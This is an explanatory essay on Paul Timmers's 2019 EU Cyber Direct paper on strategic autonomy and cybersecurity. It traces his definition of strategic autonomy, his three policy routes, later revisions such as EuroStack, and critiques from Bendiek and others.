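# Paul Timmers's 2019 paper on strategic autonomy and cybersecurity

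## What the paper asked and how it defined strategic autonomy

"Strategic Autonomy and Cybersecurity" is a policy paper by Paul Timmers, a Dutch former official of the European Commission. EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded cyber diplomacy project, published it in May 2019 in its Policy in Focus series. Timmers asks how states, and the European Union as a group of states, can keep a say in their own future when their economies depend on digital technology that others often make and that criminals and hostile governments attack. He treats strategic autonomy as a means to sovereignty and proposes three routes to autonomy: risk management, strategic partnerships with like-minded states, and the promotion of global common goods.

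Cyber diplomacy means negotiating how states should behave in cyberspace and how international law applies there. According to EU Cyber Direct's *Supporting the EU’s cyber diplomacy*, the Commission's Service for Foreign Policy Instruments funds the project, and three institutes ran its first phase from 2018: the EU Institute for Security Studies, the German Marshall Fund of the United States and the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's project page, *EU Cyber Direct*, lists workshops, conferences and policy papers meant to engage partner countries such as Brazil, China, Japan and the United States. The paper's likely readers were therefore diplomats, officials and the experts who advise them.

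Timmers made the same argument in three shorter texts: a blog post from September 2018, a 2019 interview about the paper, and a commentary from October 2019. This account is based on those texts and on the few lines of the paper that the European Cybersecurity Journal (2019) reprints beside the interview.

From 2011 to 2016 Timmers was a director in DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, where he dealt with laws and funding for cybersecurity, electronic identity and digital privacy, according to *Professor Dr Paul Timmers*, a profile by the British defence institute RUSI. The EU agreed its Network and Information Security (NIS) Directive, an early cybersecurity law, in his last year there. He joined Oxford as a visiting fellow in 2018. According to the notice for one of his talks, University of Oxford's *Will European cybersecurity policy deliver strategic autonomy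 and cyber sovereignty*, he was asking whether EU policy had the political force and money to do so, and whether the EU was the right level for it at all. That policy, partly the work of his former department, already covered cyber-resilience, industrial policy, cybercrime, defence and norms for cyberspace. This seemed sufficient, but officials had drawn up most of it before sovereignty in a digital world became *Chefsache*, a matter for the person at the top.

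### Europe in 2018 and 2019

In September 2018 Jean-Claude Juncker, then President of the European Commission, called on the EU to become more autonomous in his State of the Union speech, titled "The Hour of European Sovereignty". A few days later, Timmers opened a post for the University of Oxford's politics blog (2018) by asking how to achieve this. He could point to recent disputes, such as the one over Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. In June 2018 EU governments had discussed excluding Britain from full membership of Galileo after Brexit because they saw a risk of a "loss of strategic autonomy". Britain was a NATO ally and still an EU member, so the phrase already covered dependence on allies as well as exposure to enemies.

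Relations with the United States were poor too. In *No New Cold War*, a reply to Timmers's post, the political scientist Annegret Bendiek listed among the reasons that the United States under Donald Trump had withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal and declared NATO "obsolete". Timmers quoted Angela Merkel, then German Chancellor, who said after tense NATO and G7 summits that Europeans must take their fate into their own hands. Meanwhile, the United States was tightening limits on Chinese investment in semiconductors, telecommunications, robotics and AI, and Germany, Britain and China were stepping up similar measures.

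The dispute closest to Timmers's subject was over whether Europe should build its fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks with equipment from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer. Andrus Ansip, then the Commission Vice-President for the digital single market, explained why he was worried in an onstage interview in February 2019, which the European Cybersecurity Journal printed in the same issue as its interview with Timmers. He said a 2017 Chinese law obliges hardware and software producers to work with the intelligence services. He argued that governments had to judge the risk quickly and not wait for public proof against Huawei, because by the time such proof existed it would be too late. He put Huawei's share of the market in Europe's 3G and 4G networks at 40 per cent, and the EU wanted commercial 5G in at least one major city in every member state by 2020. Ansip did not call for a ban, and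 he noted that national security is the member states' responsibility.

Two months earlier, on 17 December 2018, the European Political Strategy Centre, the Commission's in-house think tank, had put the wider problem to five experts. The transcript is in its *Report from the High-Level Hearing ‘Strategic Autonomy in the Digital Age’* (2018). Uku Särekanno, from the authority that runs Estonia's e-government systems, gave the most concrete example. Roughly 800,000 Estonians were actively using an electronic identity card when a fault was discovered in its chip. The authority had followed the best standards and had good agreements in place, but it had no direct contract with the chip's maker. Särekanno concluded that Estonia could not control all the components of its own system.

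### Kello's sovereignty gap

The premise that sovereignty is at risk comes from Lucas Kello, another of the five experts, who then directed Oxford's Centre for Technology and Global Affairs. Kello argues in *The Virtual Weapon and International Order* (2017) that cyber aggression has three effects, which Timmers summarises in his University of Oxford post. It upsets the balance of power between states, because cyber weapons put the defender at a disadvantage. It allows a state to abandon the accepted rules of conduct and do systematic, permanent harm through intrusions and disruptions. It also brings non-state actors, many of them malevolent, into an international system that states made for themselves. Kello calls the resulting loss of state control the sovereignty gap.

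At the European Political Strategy Centre hearing, he added that non-state actors can start a crisis between states or worsen an existing one. He thought the spring 2007 attacks on Estonia's computer infrastructure had shown this clearly. He saw a risk in any future crisis of this kind that private groups would escalate it further than either government wanted.

Kello's three effects all concern attacks, but much of what worried European governments in 2019 was dependence. A supplier can have power over a network without ever attacking it. Timmers treats the two problems together. The notice for his University of Oxford talk lists international tension, growing dependency on digital technology and mounting cyberthreats as joint causes of the threat to sovereignty, and Kello's effects bear mainly on the last of these. Timmers also cites harm from cyber theft and ransomware of hundreds of billions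 of dollars a year, but a country can lose a great deal of money to criminals and remain sovereign. His other examples, hacked electoral systems and attacks on defence systems, support his premise better because they damage the state's own authority.

### The definition, part by part

Bridget Kenyon, a security chief at the French group Thales, told the Commission's hearing that strategic autonomy was "slippery" because its meaning depends on the reader. Timmers had the same complaint about policy documents, which in his view mostly mention capabilities and the need to protect sovereignty without defining the term. In the part of the paper that the European Cybersecurity Journal reprints, he defines strategic autonomy as "the ability, in terms of capacity and capabilities ..." the "essential aspects of one’s longer-term future in the economy, society, and their institutions". The 2018 post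 has nearly the same sentence, with a note crediting the French institute IFRI, which had referred to capacity and capabilities for the political, operational and industrial sides of autonomy in defence. Timmers kept both terms but did not limit his definition to defence.

Capabilities are what one knows how to do, and capacity is how much of it one can do. *Cybersecurity and Digital sovereignty* (Timmers, Punter and Stolwijk, 2024) later defined capabilities as "what is known" and capacities as "the resources to act or to produce". If a country's universities can design a secure chip but it has no factory to make it, the country has the capability without the capacity. A country with large data centres but nobody able to find an intruder in them has the opposite problem.

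A state may also be able to decide but not to act. Kello cited the San Bernardino shooting of 2015, after which the FBI presented Apple with a warrant to decrypt a terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the bureau reportedly turned to an Israeli company. Kello told the story to show how far states now rely on private firms, but it also fits Timmers's wording, because the American government had made a decision it could not carry out until a company did the work. Conversely, a state may have the engineers and money for a project but not be free to pursue it because a foreign licence forbids it.

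Timmers leaves the "essential aspects" open on purpose. To list them in the definition, he says in the interview, would let academics fix in advance what a society ought to settle by politics. He does offer a minimal set, based on widely shared ideas of sovereignty:

- safety, security and healthy living
- freedom from fear of disastrous disruption, whether from inside or outside
- the chance of an adequate income for all
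- inclusive opportunities for knowledge and cultural development
- credible authority at home and abroad

Timmers adds that a society needs each of these to an acceptable degree, not an absolute one. Opinions differ on whether to include a democratic voice for all, the supremacy of citizens' rights over the state, and the internal and external integrity of the state. These disagreements had been contributing to the disputes over cyber diplomacy at the United Nations.

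Timmers calls the definition "non-normative" but acknowledges that the choice of essential aspects is subjective. Any government can therefore use it, so the Chinese and French governments can assess their strategic autonomy in the same terms. But the definition doesn't identify which technologies a government should worry about. Two countries with identical firms, skills and suppliers could reach opposite conclusions about their own autonomy if only one considers control over its media platforms essential.

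Timmers sees strategic autonomy as a means to sovereignty, which he understands as a state's authority over its territory, people and resources, recognised by its own citizens and by other states. He thinks politicians and journalists mix up the two because they confuse ends with means. Sovereignty is an aspiration, while strategic autonomy consists of practical abilities, which makes it "much more actionable", as policy-makers usually want. This emphasis on action seems to reflect his experience as a director.

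Separating strategic autonomy from sovereignty also helps with a political difficulty. Few people object when a state seeks strategic autonomy for the sake of national sovereignty, but Timmers observed that "EU sovereignty" still caused unease, judging by the reactions to Juncker's speech. If autonomy is only a means, an alliance can build it while its members keep their sovereignty. The paper therefore applies the term to either a state or an alliance of countries, and the French minister Gérard Collomb had already spoken of "Franco-European strategic autonomy". The EU treaties limit this approach because they leave national security to each member state alone. Timmers attributes one weakness of the NIS Directive to that rule, namely that the directive harmonises information sharing less for physical infrastructure such as power plants than for digital services such as the cloud.

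The term "strategic autonomy" came from defence policy, which Timmers gives as one reason academics long neglected it. By 2019 its use had spread much further. France's 2017 defence review discussed threats in cyberspace at length and made strategic autonomy a key objective, and the EU's cybersecurity strategy referred to securing the Union's "digital economy, society and democracy". Timmers attributes this spread to the combination of pervasive digital technology, cyberthreats and international tension. Energy networks and the media now depend on digital systems, so an outsider who can disrupt those systems can affect a country's economy and politics without confronting its army.

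### Later changes to the wording

Timmers kept adjusting the definition. In *Digital Sovereignty*, a set of lecture slides, Timmers (2020) replaced the paper's "economy, society, and their institutions" with "economy, society and democracy", though he still credited the definition to 2019. The new wording matches the EU's cybersecurity strategy. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that the definition is non-normative, because a democratic voice for all had been one of the contested items in the interview a year before. It is also unclear what strategic autonomy in this version would mean for a one-party state. The same slides equate "digital sovereignty" with "digital strategic autonomy", even though strategic autonomy is otherwise the means and sovereignty the end. Timmers later acknowledged that this usage was "somewhat confusing".

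The more useful change came two years later, when Timmers (2022), in *Strategic Autonomy Tech Alliances*, added control to capabilities and capacity. He described strategic autonomy as control of the capabilities and capacities a state needs to safeguard its sovereignty. Timmers and colleagues define control as how much say one has over the other two. The example of mobile networks may explain why he added it. He wrote in 2022 that governments had long relied on risk management in that sector and had become so dependent on Chinese makers of 5G equipment that they feared for their national security.

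Suppose a country's operators run a good 5G network on equipment from a single foreign supplier. They have the engineers to plan and operate it, and the masts, spectrum and money to cover the whole territory. But only the supplier can inspect the base station software, the supplier sends out the updates, and replacing the equipment would take years. The supplier's home government then passes a law requiring the company to help its intelligence services, and the country's parliament votes to remove the equipment. The country has decided but cannot yet act, because switching the network off would do more damage than the spying it fears.

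Under the 2019 definition, this country falls short of strategic autonomy because it lacks the knowledge to inspect the equipment and the resources to replace it. The shortfall is easier to see under the 2022 wording, since the operators have a working network but little control over it. Estonia was in much the same position with its identity cards. A testing laboratory, a second supplier or a contract that gives the operators the final say on updates would each restore some control, and none would require the country to make its own antennas.

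## The policy options and the case for each

A government that lacks control over a technology can limit the risk and live with it, share control with states it trusts, help put the technology beyond any single state's control, or make everything itself. Timmers thinks at most the United States and China could make everything themselves. In the 2018 University of Oxford post, he grouped international norms with alliances. By 2019 he had moved norms to risk management, which makes sense because they are meant to restrain states that are not allies.

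### Risk management

Under risk management, a government assumes that attacks and faults will happen and tries to keep the damage tolerable. The work follows a cycle: identify, protect, detect, defend, recover. In a hospital, for example, technical staff would list the machines that patients' lives depend on, update them and restrict access, watch the network for unusual traffic, cut off any part an intruder had reached, and restore the rest from backups. Power companies, waterworks and cloud providers do the same on a larger scale. The state adds intelligence and crisis exercises, and insurance can cover some of the financial loss.

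Much of the effort goes into detection. Timmers cites one account that attackers make half a trillion attempts on the New York Stock Exchange a day, of which only 30 to 40 matter. Some security experts think digital systems are now too complex to harden against a sophisticated attacker, so governments do better to spot intrusions quickly and respond.

The case for risk management is mostly practical. A government can start at once, without a partner's consent and without shutting out any supplier, and it will need resilience whatever else it does. Timmers wrote in 2020 that most cyber policy at the time took this approach. Governments can also draw on existing experience, for instance that of SWIFT, the banks' international messaging network, and of the national emergency response teams that cooperate under the NIS Directive. Timmers attaches the conditions that efforts to make everyone watchful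 should not produce a surveillance society, let some firms freeload on the precautions of others, or give companies cover for collusion.

Norms extend the approach to how other governments behave. A group of governmental experts at the United Nations has developed norms of restraint, transparency and compatible governance. States put these norms into practice through confidence-building measures, which are practical steps that let each side see how the other behaves. Under a norm of restraint, states promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure. For transparency, they can exchange information about threats, hold joint exercises or, much more ambitiously, let an independent party inspect their software. Compatible governance could mean consulting the World Health Organization, industry and civil society about protecting hospitals, and then comparing what they learn.

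Timmers conceded that governments had struggled to carry out such measures. In 2019 the measures seemed to work only where strategic autonomy was least at stake, as in the global alliance against child abuse or the training of police. For most critical infrastructure, he called worldwide exchange of information "still a dream". He thought health was the best sector to try because it was the most civilian.

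Risk management also means accepting that some risk will remain. Insurance may cover financial losses, but Timmers asks how many deaths the public would accept before it stopped regarding the state as legitimate. He mentions the WannaCry attack of 2017, which hit many British hospitals and may have caused deaths.

The cycle also fails to address threats that nobody detects. A supplier could hide a "kill switch" in a telephone network, to be used in a conflict or set off by accident. It could also leak industrial secrets so slowly that nobody notices until a country has lost its competitive position. Britain tried to address this danger by inspecting Huawei's code, with help from its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. Critics whom Timmers cites objected that the arrangement left out the Chinese government, which might order Huawei to insert vulnerabilities regardless of what the company had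 agreed to.

Updates are another difficulty because suppliers change their software far faster than people can read it. The code running in the network may therefore no longer match the code that inspectors approved. Timmers saw some hope in using blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to lock software versions. This would reveal unauthorised changes, but not flaws that inspectors had missed in the approved version.

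By 2022 Timmers had concluded that resilience is necessary for sovereignty but not sufficient. In his example of Chinese 5G equipment, he may judge risk management too harshly. European governments could have treated reliance on one supplier as a risk and limited it early, and some of the EU's later 5G security measures were meant to make up for their failure to do so. But risk management does not create a second supplier if none exists.

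### Strategic partnerships

In a strategic partnership, the partners jointly supply and control the technologies they consider most critical. Timmers argues for this mainly on grounds of scale, because if only the United States and China can hope to control the development of their own key technologies, everyone else needs allies. Making computer chips, for example, takes research, design, materials, fabrication plants and packaging, and Europe has fallen behind in design and fabrication.

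Governments have to decide which technologies are critical and whom to trust with them. The list of critical systems, once mostly military, may now include telecoms, cloud services and electricity grids, and a government that puts everything on it will run out of money and partners. Timmers wants partners to be like-minded, which broadly means sharing an outlook on individual rights, economic governance and democracy "to an acceptable degree", a standard that leaves a lot to political judgement.

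The cloud project GAIA-X shows how hard it is to draw the line. In 2019 Timmers described it as a German proposal for a Europeans-only cloud. By 2022 it had Chinese participants, and he reported doubts about whether it could still credibly support European autonomy. He suggested creating an EU core inside the project, but also thought it might help turn some of Europe's work on trusted cloud services into a global common good.

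Partnership requires pooling sovereignty. Each partner must be able to influence the direction of the work and build in its own values, so none can decide alone. EU members routinely pool sovereignty in trade, but they guard their control over national security, as the negotiations on the NIS Directive showed.

Partnership also doesn't settle how to deal with countries that aren't partners. Timmers would complement it with strategic interdependence, which Bendiek had proposed as an alternative to strategic autonomy. The EU and the United States need Chinese rare earth metals for semiconductors, while China needs Western chip designs and manufacturing equipment. Both sides would lose by breaking off trade, which ideally keeps them from escalating a dispute. But Timmers noted in April 2022 that Russia's attack on Ukraine had destabilised such mutual dependencies in energy, finance and materials.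 Where mutual dependence fails, he suggests finding more suppliers.

#### The 2022 test for technology alliances

Governments describe all kinds of cooperation as strategic, from solemn declarations to research projects. In the same 2022 brief Timmers proposed a test to tell which of them could contribute to autonomy. An alliance needs three anchors:

- political: governments state a shared interest and back it with policy
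- industrial: the companies that make or use the technology take part
- technological: the work concentrates on a technology critical for autonomy

Timmers also asks for a strategic plan with tasks, deadlines and resources, in which the partners need each other's contributions. He then gives each technology up to three pluses per anchor and adds up the pluses.

| Technology | Political | Industrial | Technological | Total |
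|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | +++ | +++ | +++ | 9 |
| Cloud | ++ | +++ | +++ | 8 |
| Cybersecurity | +++ | ++ | ++ | 7 |
| Quantum | ++ | ++ | +++ | 7 |
| 5G/6G | ++ | ++ | ++ | 6 |
| Supercomputing | + | ++ | ++ | 5 |
| AI | ++ | + | ++ | 5 |
| Internet of Things | – | ++ | ++ | 4 |

Semiconductors came first because the Commission had just proposed the EU Chips Act, with a €43 billion investment plan, and because there was already an industrial alliance whose members had to show that no third country controlled them. The Internet of Things (networked devices, from road sensors to hospital equipment) had an active industry but received little political attention.

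The marks are Timmers's own judgements. He treats all three anchors as the primary condition for an alliance, but the total score can hide the absence of one. The Internet of Things scores four without any political anchor, only one point behind supercomputing. The separate columns are more useful than the total because they show a government which part is missing.

An alliance that passes the test may still fail. Timmers acknowledges that research offers little evidence that such alliances deliver the capabilities, capacities and control they aim for, partly because the debate outside defence is recent. He also warns that EU countries left out of a project may demand compensation, ministers may lose interest after an election, and partners may hide their differences by adopting too many goals.

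Competition policy can also hinder strategic autonomy. When the French group Thales took over the security company Gemalto, competition authorities required Thales to sell its nShield business, which made hardware security modules, the devices that protect cryptographic keys. An American company eventually acquired the business, putting a sensitive European technology under foreign ownership.

### Global common goods

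Some digital assets are useful to everyone, and Timmers proposes protecting them under governance that no single state or company dominates. His precedent is the protection of the ozone layer. In the 1980s scientists identified a growing hole in the layer and worked with policymakers and industry to reduce emissions of CFCs, the chemicals responsible. Within two years states signed the Montreal Protocol, which led to a ban on CFCs, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. Timmers stresses that common concern and precaution kept worries about sovereignty in check.

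The agreement to protect the ozone layer shows that states will accept limits for a shared benefit. It is less reassuring about their motives in cyberspace, because spies and armies have many uses for insecure software, whereas hardly any government stood to gain from ozone depletion.

Timmers's best example, the "public core" of the internet, avoids much of this difficulty. The public core, an idea he takes from Dennis Broeders, includes the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and the protocols networks use to exchange data. Two international bodies, ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force, already look after these. Almost every state depends on the public core, so an attacker who damaged it would probably hurt their own country too.

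He would go further by promoting open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and change, so that suppliers' secrecy would no longer obstruct inspection. Another possibility is distributed security. The University of Oxford post cites the start-up Xage, which used blockchain to authenticate industrial control systems without a central authority. Timmers thinks Europe would be a credible promoter of all this because its research programmes and public administrations have long favoured open source. He wanted Horizon Europe, the EU's coming research programme of about €100 billion, to prioritise such work.

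In the 2018 post, Timmers also suggested that states could rely on "truly global tech companies" for cyber-defence. This fits badly with his 2019 argument that common goods should prevent domination by any state or non-state actor. A company that operates globally may still answer to the government of the country where it has its headquarters.

Timmers argues that giving up some control is in a state's own interest. No government has the resources to defend everything, so sharing the protection of the internet's core lets a state spend more on what it cannot share, such as the armed forces, the courts or even schools. The state also gets a fair share in governing the common asset. This is the most original part of his case, because it makes giving up some control a way to protect sovereignty. This arrangement looks good for a small state, which could never have controlled the domain name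 system anyway, but a large state that hopes to dominate the system has more to lose.

Timmers admits that the necessary governance does not exist. Existing internet bodies are poorly equipped, it is unclear what should replace them, and a state could covertly capture any new institution. Governments would also have to recognise the open-source community as a major actor, which those who want states alone to run the world would resist. Even at the United Nations, most cyber norms concern risk management, which Timmers finds a remarkable limit for an organisation meant to serve all humanity.

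Timmers uses SWIFT as a working model. It dates from 1973 and serves 11,000 parties, mostly financial companies, in over 200 countries. The G-10 central banks oversee it. He concludes from it that governments and industry need a careful balance and a clear focus, though he says SWIFT does not provide all the answers.

In his October 2020 slides, Timmers called global common goods "under-rated" and thought they might be best for sovereignty, global business and "even for humanity". Two years later he was more cautious, saying they could bring strategic autonomy "in specific instances", while alliances of like-minded countries were the most important of the routes he considered.

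### Going it alone and own capabilities

When Timmers named the approaches he had outlined in the 2019 paper, he listed risk management, partnerships of the like-minded and the global common good, then added going it alone as a fourth. Summaries of the paper sometimes list "building own capabilities" as one of its options, but his list does not support this.

Own capabilities are the skills, firms and infrastructure that a state or the EU itself controls, and every option requires some of them. A country cannot manage risk without people who can find an intruder, and it has little influence in a partnership if it only buys what the others make. The Netherlands, for instance, could train more cryptographers to become a better partner to France without trying to make all its own chips. Going it alone, by contrast, means relying on one's own capabilities for all critical technology.

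Timmers observed in 2019 that self-sufficiency was becoming more popular in Washington and Beijing, despite "dire consequences for global trade". Self-sufficiency is inefficient and would require states to break up global supply chains. Timmers wrote in 2022 that it is generally neither feasible nor desirable for the EU. He cited estimates from the Boston Consulting Group and the American Semiconductor Industry Association that, compared with fully local supply chains, a global open market for chips avoided $0.9–1.2 trillion of initial investment, saved $45–125 billion a year and made chips 35–65 per cent cheaper.

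An industry association whose members sell chips worldwide has an interest in open markets. The figures also compare two extremes, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of making a few critical components at home. Timmers allows for exceptions of this kind, such as hardware security modules, because whoever controls them can expose a government's most sensitive data. He also prefers an EU-only alliance for quantum communications.

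Timmers later set higher goals for European control. In 2024 he and his colleagues recommended that the Netherlands aim for full cybersecurity sovereignty within ten years, through partnerships that its politicians accept. None of the experts they interviewed thought the country could do this alone. Some wanted to limit the partnership to the EU, while others would include trusted countries such as the United States. Non-European companies then held 75 per cent of the cloud market, up from 65 per cent in 2019.

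The clearest change came in *EuroStack* (2025), a plan for a European digital infrastructure whose three lead authors are Bria, Timmers and Gernone. *EuroStack* describes digital technology as a stack of seven layers, from raw materials and chips through networks, devices and cloud services to software, data and AI. Each layer relies on those below it, so a European cloud service still depends on foreign suppliers if its chips come from abroad. The plan calls for European components throughout the stack and for critical infrastructure to remain under European jurisdiction. According to a summary by the publisher, Bertelsmann Stiftung, this would take roughly a decade and around €300 billion of investment.

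Europe's own capabilities clearly carry more weight in EuroStack than in Timmers's 2019 paper. In 2019 he mainly asked whom Europe should work with, whereas EuroStack sets out what it should build. He told Plantera, in *EuroStack is Europe's bid for digital strategic autonomy*, that "digital transformation without industrial policy is no longer enough". Drawing on the economist Dani Rodrik, he wanted to give new industries room to grow and expose them to competition once they were ready. Governments often find it hard to judge when an industry is ready, and protected companies have a strong incentive to say they are not.

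He still does not advocate autarky, however. The report, as quoted in TelecomTV's *Europe aims for digital independence with EuroStack*, repeats that full self-sufficiency is "neither feasible nor desirable", and it promotes international cooperation alongside European capabilities. Its budget of €300 billion over ten years, or €30 billion a year, also suggests that self-sufficiency is not the aim. That is less than half the lowest estimate Timmers cited in 2022, when he put the amount Europe would need to catch up with the United States and China in all digital areas at €65–125 billion a year. Bria and colleagues also rely on common-good methods, such as open-source software and the open chip standard RISC-V.

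### Combining the options

Timmers thought governments could use different options for different areas at the same time. In 2019 he gave the example of a state that manages the risk to its health sector, with support from a UN norm against harming civilian infrastructure. The same state invests with like-minded partners in supercomputing or in 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. It also promotes the protection of the internet's core as a global common good.

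In the example, the choice of option depends on the consequences of a failure and who could prevent it. Hospitals have to keep running today with whatever equipment they have, so risk management comes first. Supercomputers and 6G are expensive and still developing, which gives partners time to gain control before they become dependent. No country can secure the internet's core alone, so countries have to cooperate to protect it.

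A single technology may need more than one option. For 5G and 6G, Timmers later proposed that like-minded countries work together on security while European and Chinese companies continue to cooperate on other aspects. He also proposed that, ideally, a global body with a balance of governments and industry take over some parts. Supercomputing fit a single option less clearly than his example suggested. The EU's joint programme, EuroHPC, had American and Chinese companies in its partner associations, and he thought Europe still had to decide whether it wanted control of the machines or only enough computing power for other strategic work. If it only needs the computing power, it can buy more of the machines abroad.

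## Objections and the paper's place in EU policy debate

Bendiek, who answered Timmers's 2018 post, doubted that Europe should seek strategic autonomy at all. Two later arguments also bear on Timmers's 2019 paper, although neither was a reply to it: that security depends less on control than on having alternatives and being able to recover, and that the EU is too divided to pursue autonomy coherently.

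### Does seeking autonomy provoke rivalry?

The University of Oxford blog ran Bendiek's piece in 2018 as a counterpoint to Timmers, but she mainly criticised the EU's 2016 Global Strategy, which had made strategic autonomy an official aim. Bendiek found the aim understandable after Trump's election but thought it unachievable. She argued that seventeen new joint defence projects fell far short of a European army and that the member states had no common view of the United States, Russia or China. Governments in Central and Eastern Europe also feared for NATO, which they considered essential to their survival.

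Her more serious objection was that the attempt would do harm. The EU had relied on trade and integration and tried to settle conflicts through cooperation or law, whereas the first plans under the Global Strategy stressed isolation and territorial defence. She expected old confrontations to return and bring arms races if Europeans came to see their ties with other countries mainly as weapons that could be used against them. She wanted confidence-building measures instead, along with "strategic interdependence", the idea that security grows out of joint work on trade, climate, migration and digitisation, with help from bodies such as the African Union and the NATO-Russia Council. Her best evidence was the long peace that European integration had brought.

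Much of this criticism does not apply to Timmers, who had already proposed alliances and less state control in the University of Oxford post. But partnering with like-minded states also sets apart those that are not like-minded, and Bendiek's worry applies to how Europe would treat them.

Timmers adopted her term in his October 2019 commentary, using interdependence to complement partnerships. A year later, in his slides, he combined the two as "open strategic autonomy", a phrase then becoming popular in Brussels. In *Nederlandse strategische autonomie en cybersecurity*, a study for a Dutch government advisory council, Timmers and Dezeure (2021) explain that the interdependence is meant for important parties that are not like-minded. Foreign companies remain welcome in the EU if they meet its conditions.

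This answers the charge of isolationism but not Bendiek's main objection. She proposed interdependence as an alternative to dividing the world into friends and foes. Timmers first makes that division and then uses interdependence to manage relations with the countries on the other side. His version works because a break would hurt both sides. That is close to deterrence, which Bendiek had said should not be Europe's means of choice.

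Bendiek also moved closer to Timmers's position, and by 2019 the two sides differed more in emphasis than in policy. In a comment published that year by her institute, SWP, she and Martin Schallbruch discussed the EU Cybersecurity Act, which set up common security certification. They thought it could open a European path between the American and Chinese models if the EU combined digital sovereignty with strategic interdependence.

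Galileo offers some evidence on who was right. The United States, whose military runs GPS, could deliberately make the civilian signal less accurate. According to Timmers and Dezeure, it did this to the Indian army in 1999, and India then decided to build its own system. The European Commission had complained about Europe's dependence on GPS as early as 1994. When the EU planned Galileo, the United States objected to the chosen frequencies because it could not jam Galileo without disturbing its own military signal, and the EU gave way in 2004.

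The attempt at autonomy did cause a quarrel with an ally, but diplomats settled it. Europe also gained something before it had launched any satellites. In 2000 the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal, which Timmers and Dezeure attribute to the prospect of a European competitor. The case is less relevant to China or Russia, because Europe has no alliance with them to contain a dispute. Russia's conduct counts against Bendiek's argument, since neither trade nor the NATO-Russia Council kept it from attacking Ukraine in 2022.

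### Control or the ability to recover

A 2026 essay, Eesti Elu's *Thin sovereignty, thick autonomy*, argues against control. It defines digital sovereignty as ultimate authority over infrastructure and data, and digital autonomy as the ability to keep systems working under stress. It recommends that the EU keep sovereignty "thin", limited to a few sensitive functions, and make autonomy "thick". For Timmers, by contrast, autonomy is a means to sovereignty, and since 2022 his definition of autonomy has included control. The essay's concept of autonomy is closer to what he calls risk management.

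The author gives three reasons not to seek control over everything. National versions of "sovereign" infrastructure don't work well together, which slows the common response to an attack. Duplicating data centres without a global market wastes money. The author's example is Gaia-X, which is fragmented and little used. A Europe that excludes useful foreign technology also has fewer options when something breaks.

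Denmark is the main case study. After the European Court of Justice limited transfers of personal data to the United States, Danish authorities restricted Google and Microsoft software in schools and parts of the public sector. Their grounds were legal, since American law can compel these companies to hand over foreigners' data, and they did not claim that the software was insecure. The author argues that the change disrupted work and probably made it harder to install security updates and respond to incidents, but gives no measurements. It is still useful to distinguish legal exposure from technical security, because a government can reduce its exposure to foreign courts without getting better at withstanding ransomware.

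Timmers and Dezeure describe two attacks that support the essay. In March 2019 ransomware forced the Norwegian aluminium company Hydro to stop production at several sites and switch to manual operation where it could. That December, attackers encrypted files at Maastricht University and reached its backup servers, and the university paid the ransom. The deciding factor was whether the victims had another way to work, and buying from European suppliers would not have given Maastricht a working backup.

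Recovery helps mainly when a system stops working. Security also involves protecting the confidentiality and integrity of information, and Timmers and Dezeure classify threats along these lines. Under confidentiality, they list the systematic theft of Dutch companies' intellectual property and spying by friendly countries. A company can restore its files from a backup, but a competitor that stole a design still has it, so for secrets, controlling access matters more than recovering quickly.

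The author addresses much of this middle ground. Suppliers would disclose which foreign laws apply to them, and customers would encrypt their data with keys that the supplier doesn't hold. Suppliers would also have to tell customers about foreign demands for data and challenge those demands in court before complying. These are forms of control without ownership, so the author's position is closer to Timmers's than the slogan suggests.

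It is harder to see where the alternative suppliers would come from. The author wants governments to buy together and insist on portability so that they can switch suppliers. If the only suppliers large enough are American, switching protects a government from a supplier's bankruptcy or technical failure, but not from an order by the US government. Avoiding that risk requires somebody to build and pay for a supplier under a different jurisdiction, which brings back the industrial policy the essay was meant to avoid. On the other hand, Timmers and Dezeure themselves wrote in 2021 that Europe no longer seemed able to catch up in cloud services.

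Both sides would start with the most sensitive systems. The author proposes three tiers, with strict control only for classified systems and those that keep the government running. Suppliers to the second tier, which covers energy, health, finance and transport, must meet conditions, while general administration falls into a third tier with minimal restrictions. In their 2024 study for the Dutch research organisation TNO, Timmers and colleagues propose three phases, also beginning with the core of government. But their first priorities include public administrations, cloud services and critical financial systems, and the later phases extend the effort to business and consumer systems, moving towards full cybersecurity sovereignty. The essay's author intends the tiers as permanent limits and warns against this kind of expansion, in which officials class routine systems as essential.

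The experts whom Timmers and colleagues interviewed were divided over the same question. Some regarded partial control as an unacceptable risk to democracy. Others thought that governments could manage outside threats and that the remaining damage would be smaller than the loss from giving up open trade and the free flow of innovation. A third group believed Europe had permanently lost some areas and should concentrate on new ones. In 2023, Freddy Dezeure, Timmers's co-author in 2021, and two others called on Microsoft, Amazon and Google to make their products highly secure by default. Dezeure still supported sovereignty, but he wanted the companies Europe already depended on to provide protection in the meantime.

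### Can the EU act as one?

When the Commission proposed the NIS Directive in 2013, opponents invoked Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which reserves national security to the member states. The Commission had based its proposal on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market. The EU has strong powers in that field because national exceptions would obstruct trade. It could therefore legislate on the security of power plants by treating it as a market question.

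Timmers and Dezeure checked how far this method would go. They listed what a country might want to protect for the sake of its sovereignty and looked for a legal basis for each. A selection:

| To be protected | Possible treaty basis | EU mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Selected physical and digital infrastructure | Internal market | Strong |
| Telecommunications | Internal market | Strong |
| Industrial infrastructure | Internal market | Strong |
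| | Industrial policy | Weak |
| Social and other media | Internal market | Strong |
| | Fundamental rights | Weak |
| Intellectual property | Research | Medium |
| | Internal market, industrial policy | Weak |
| Education | No real basis | None |

The EU's powers depend on how close something is to the market, which is a poor guide to how dangerous losing it would be. Timmers and Dezeure consider cyber theft of intellectual property one of the greatest threats to Europe's future, yet the EU has no strong mandate to prevent it. During the pandemic, schools came to rely on digital platforms owned mostly by non-European companies, an area where the EU could do least.

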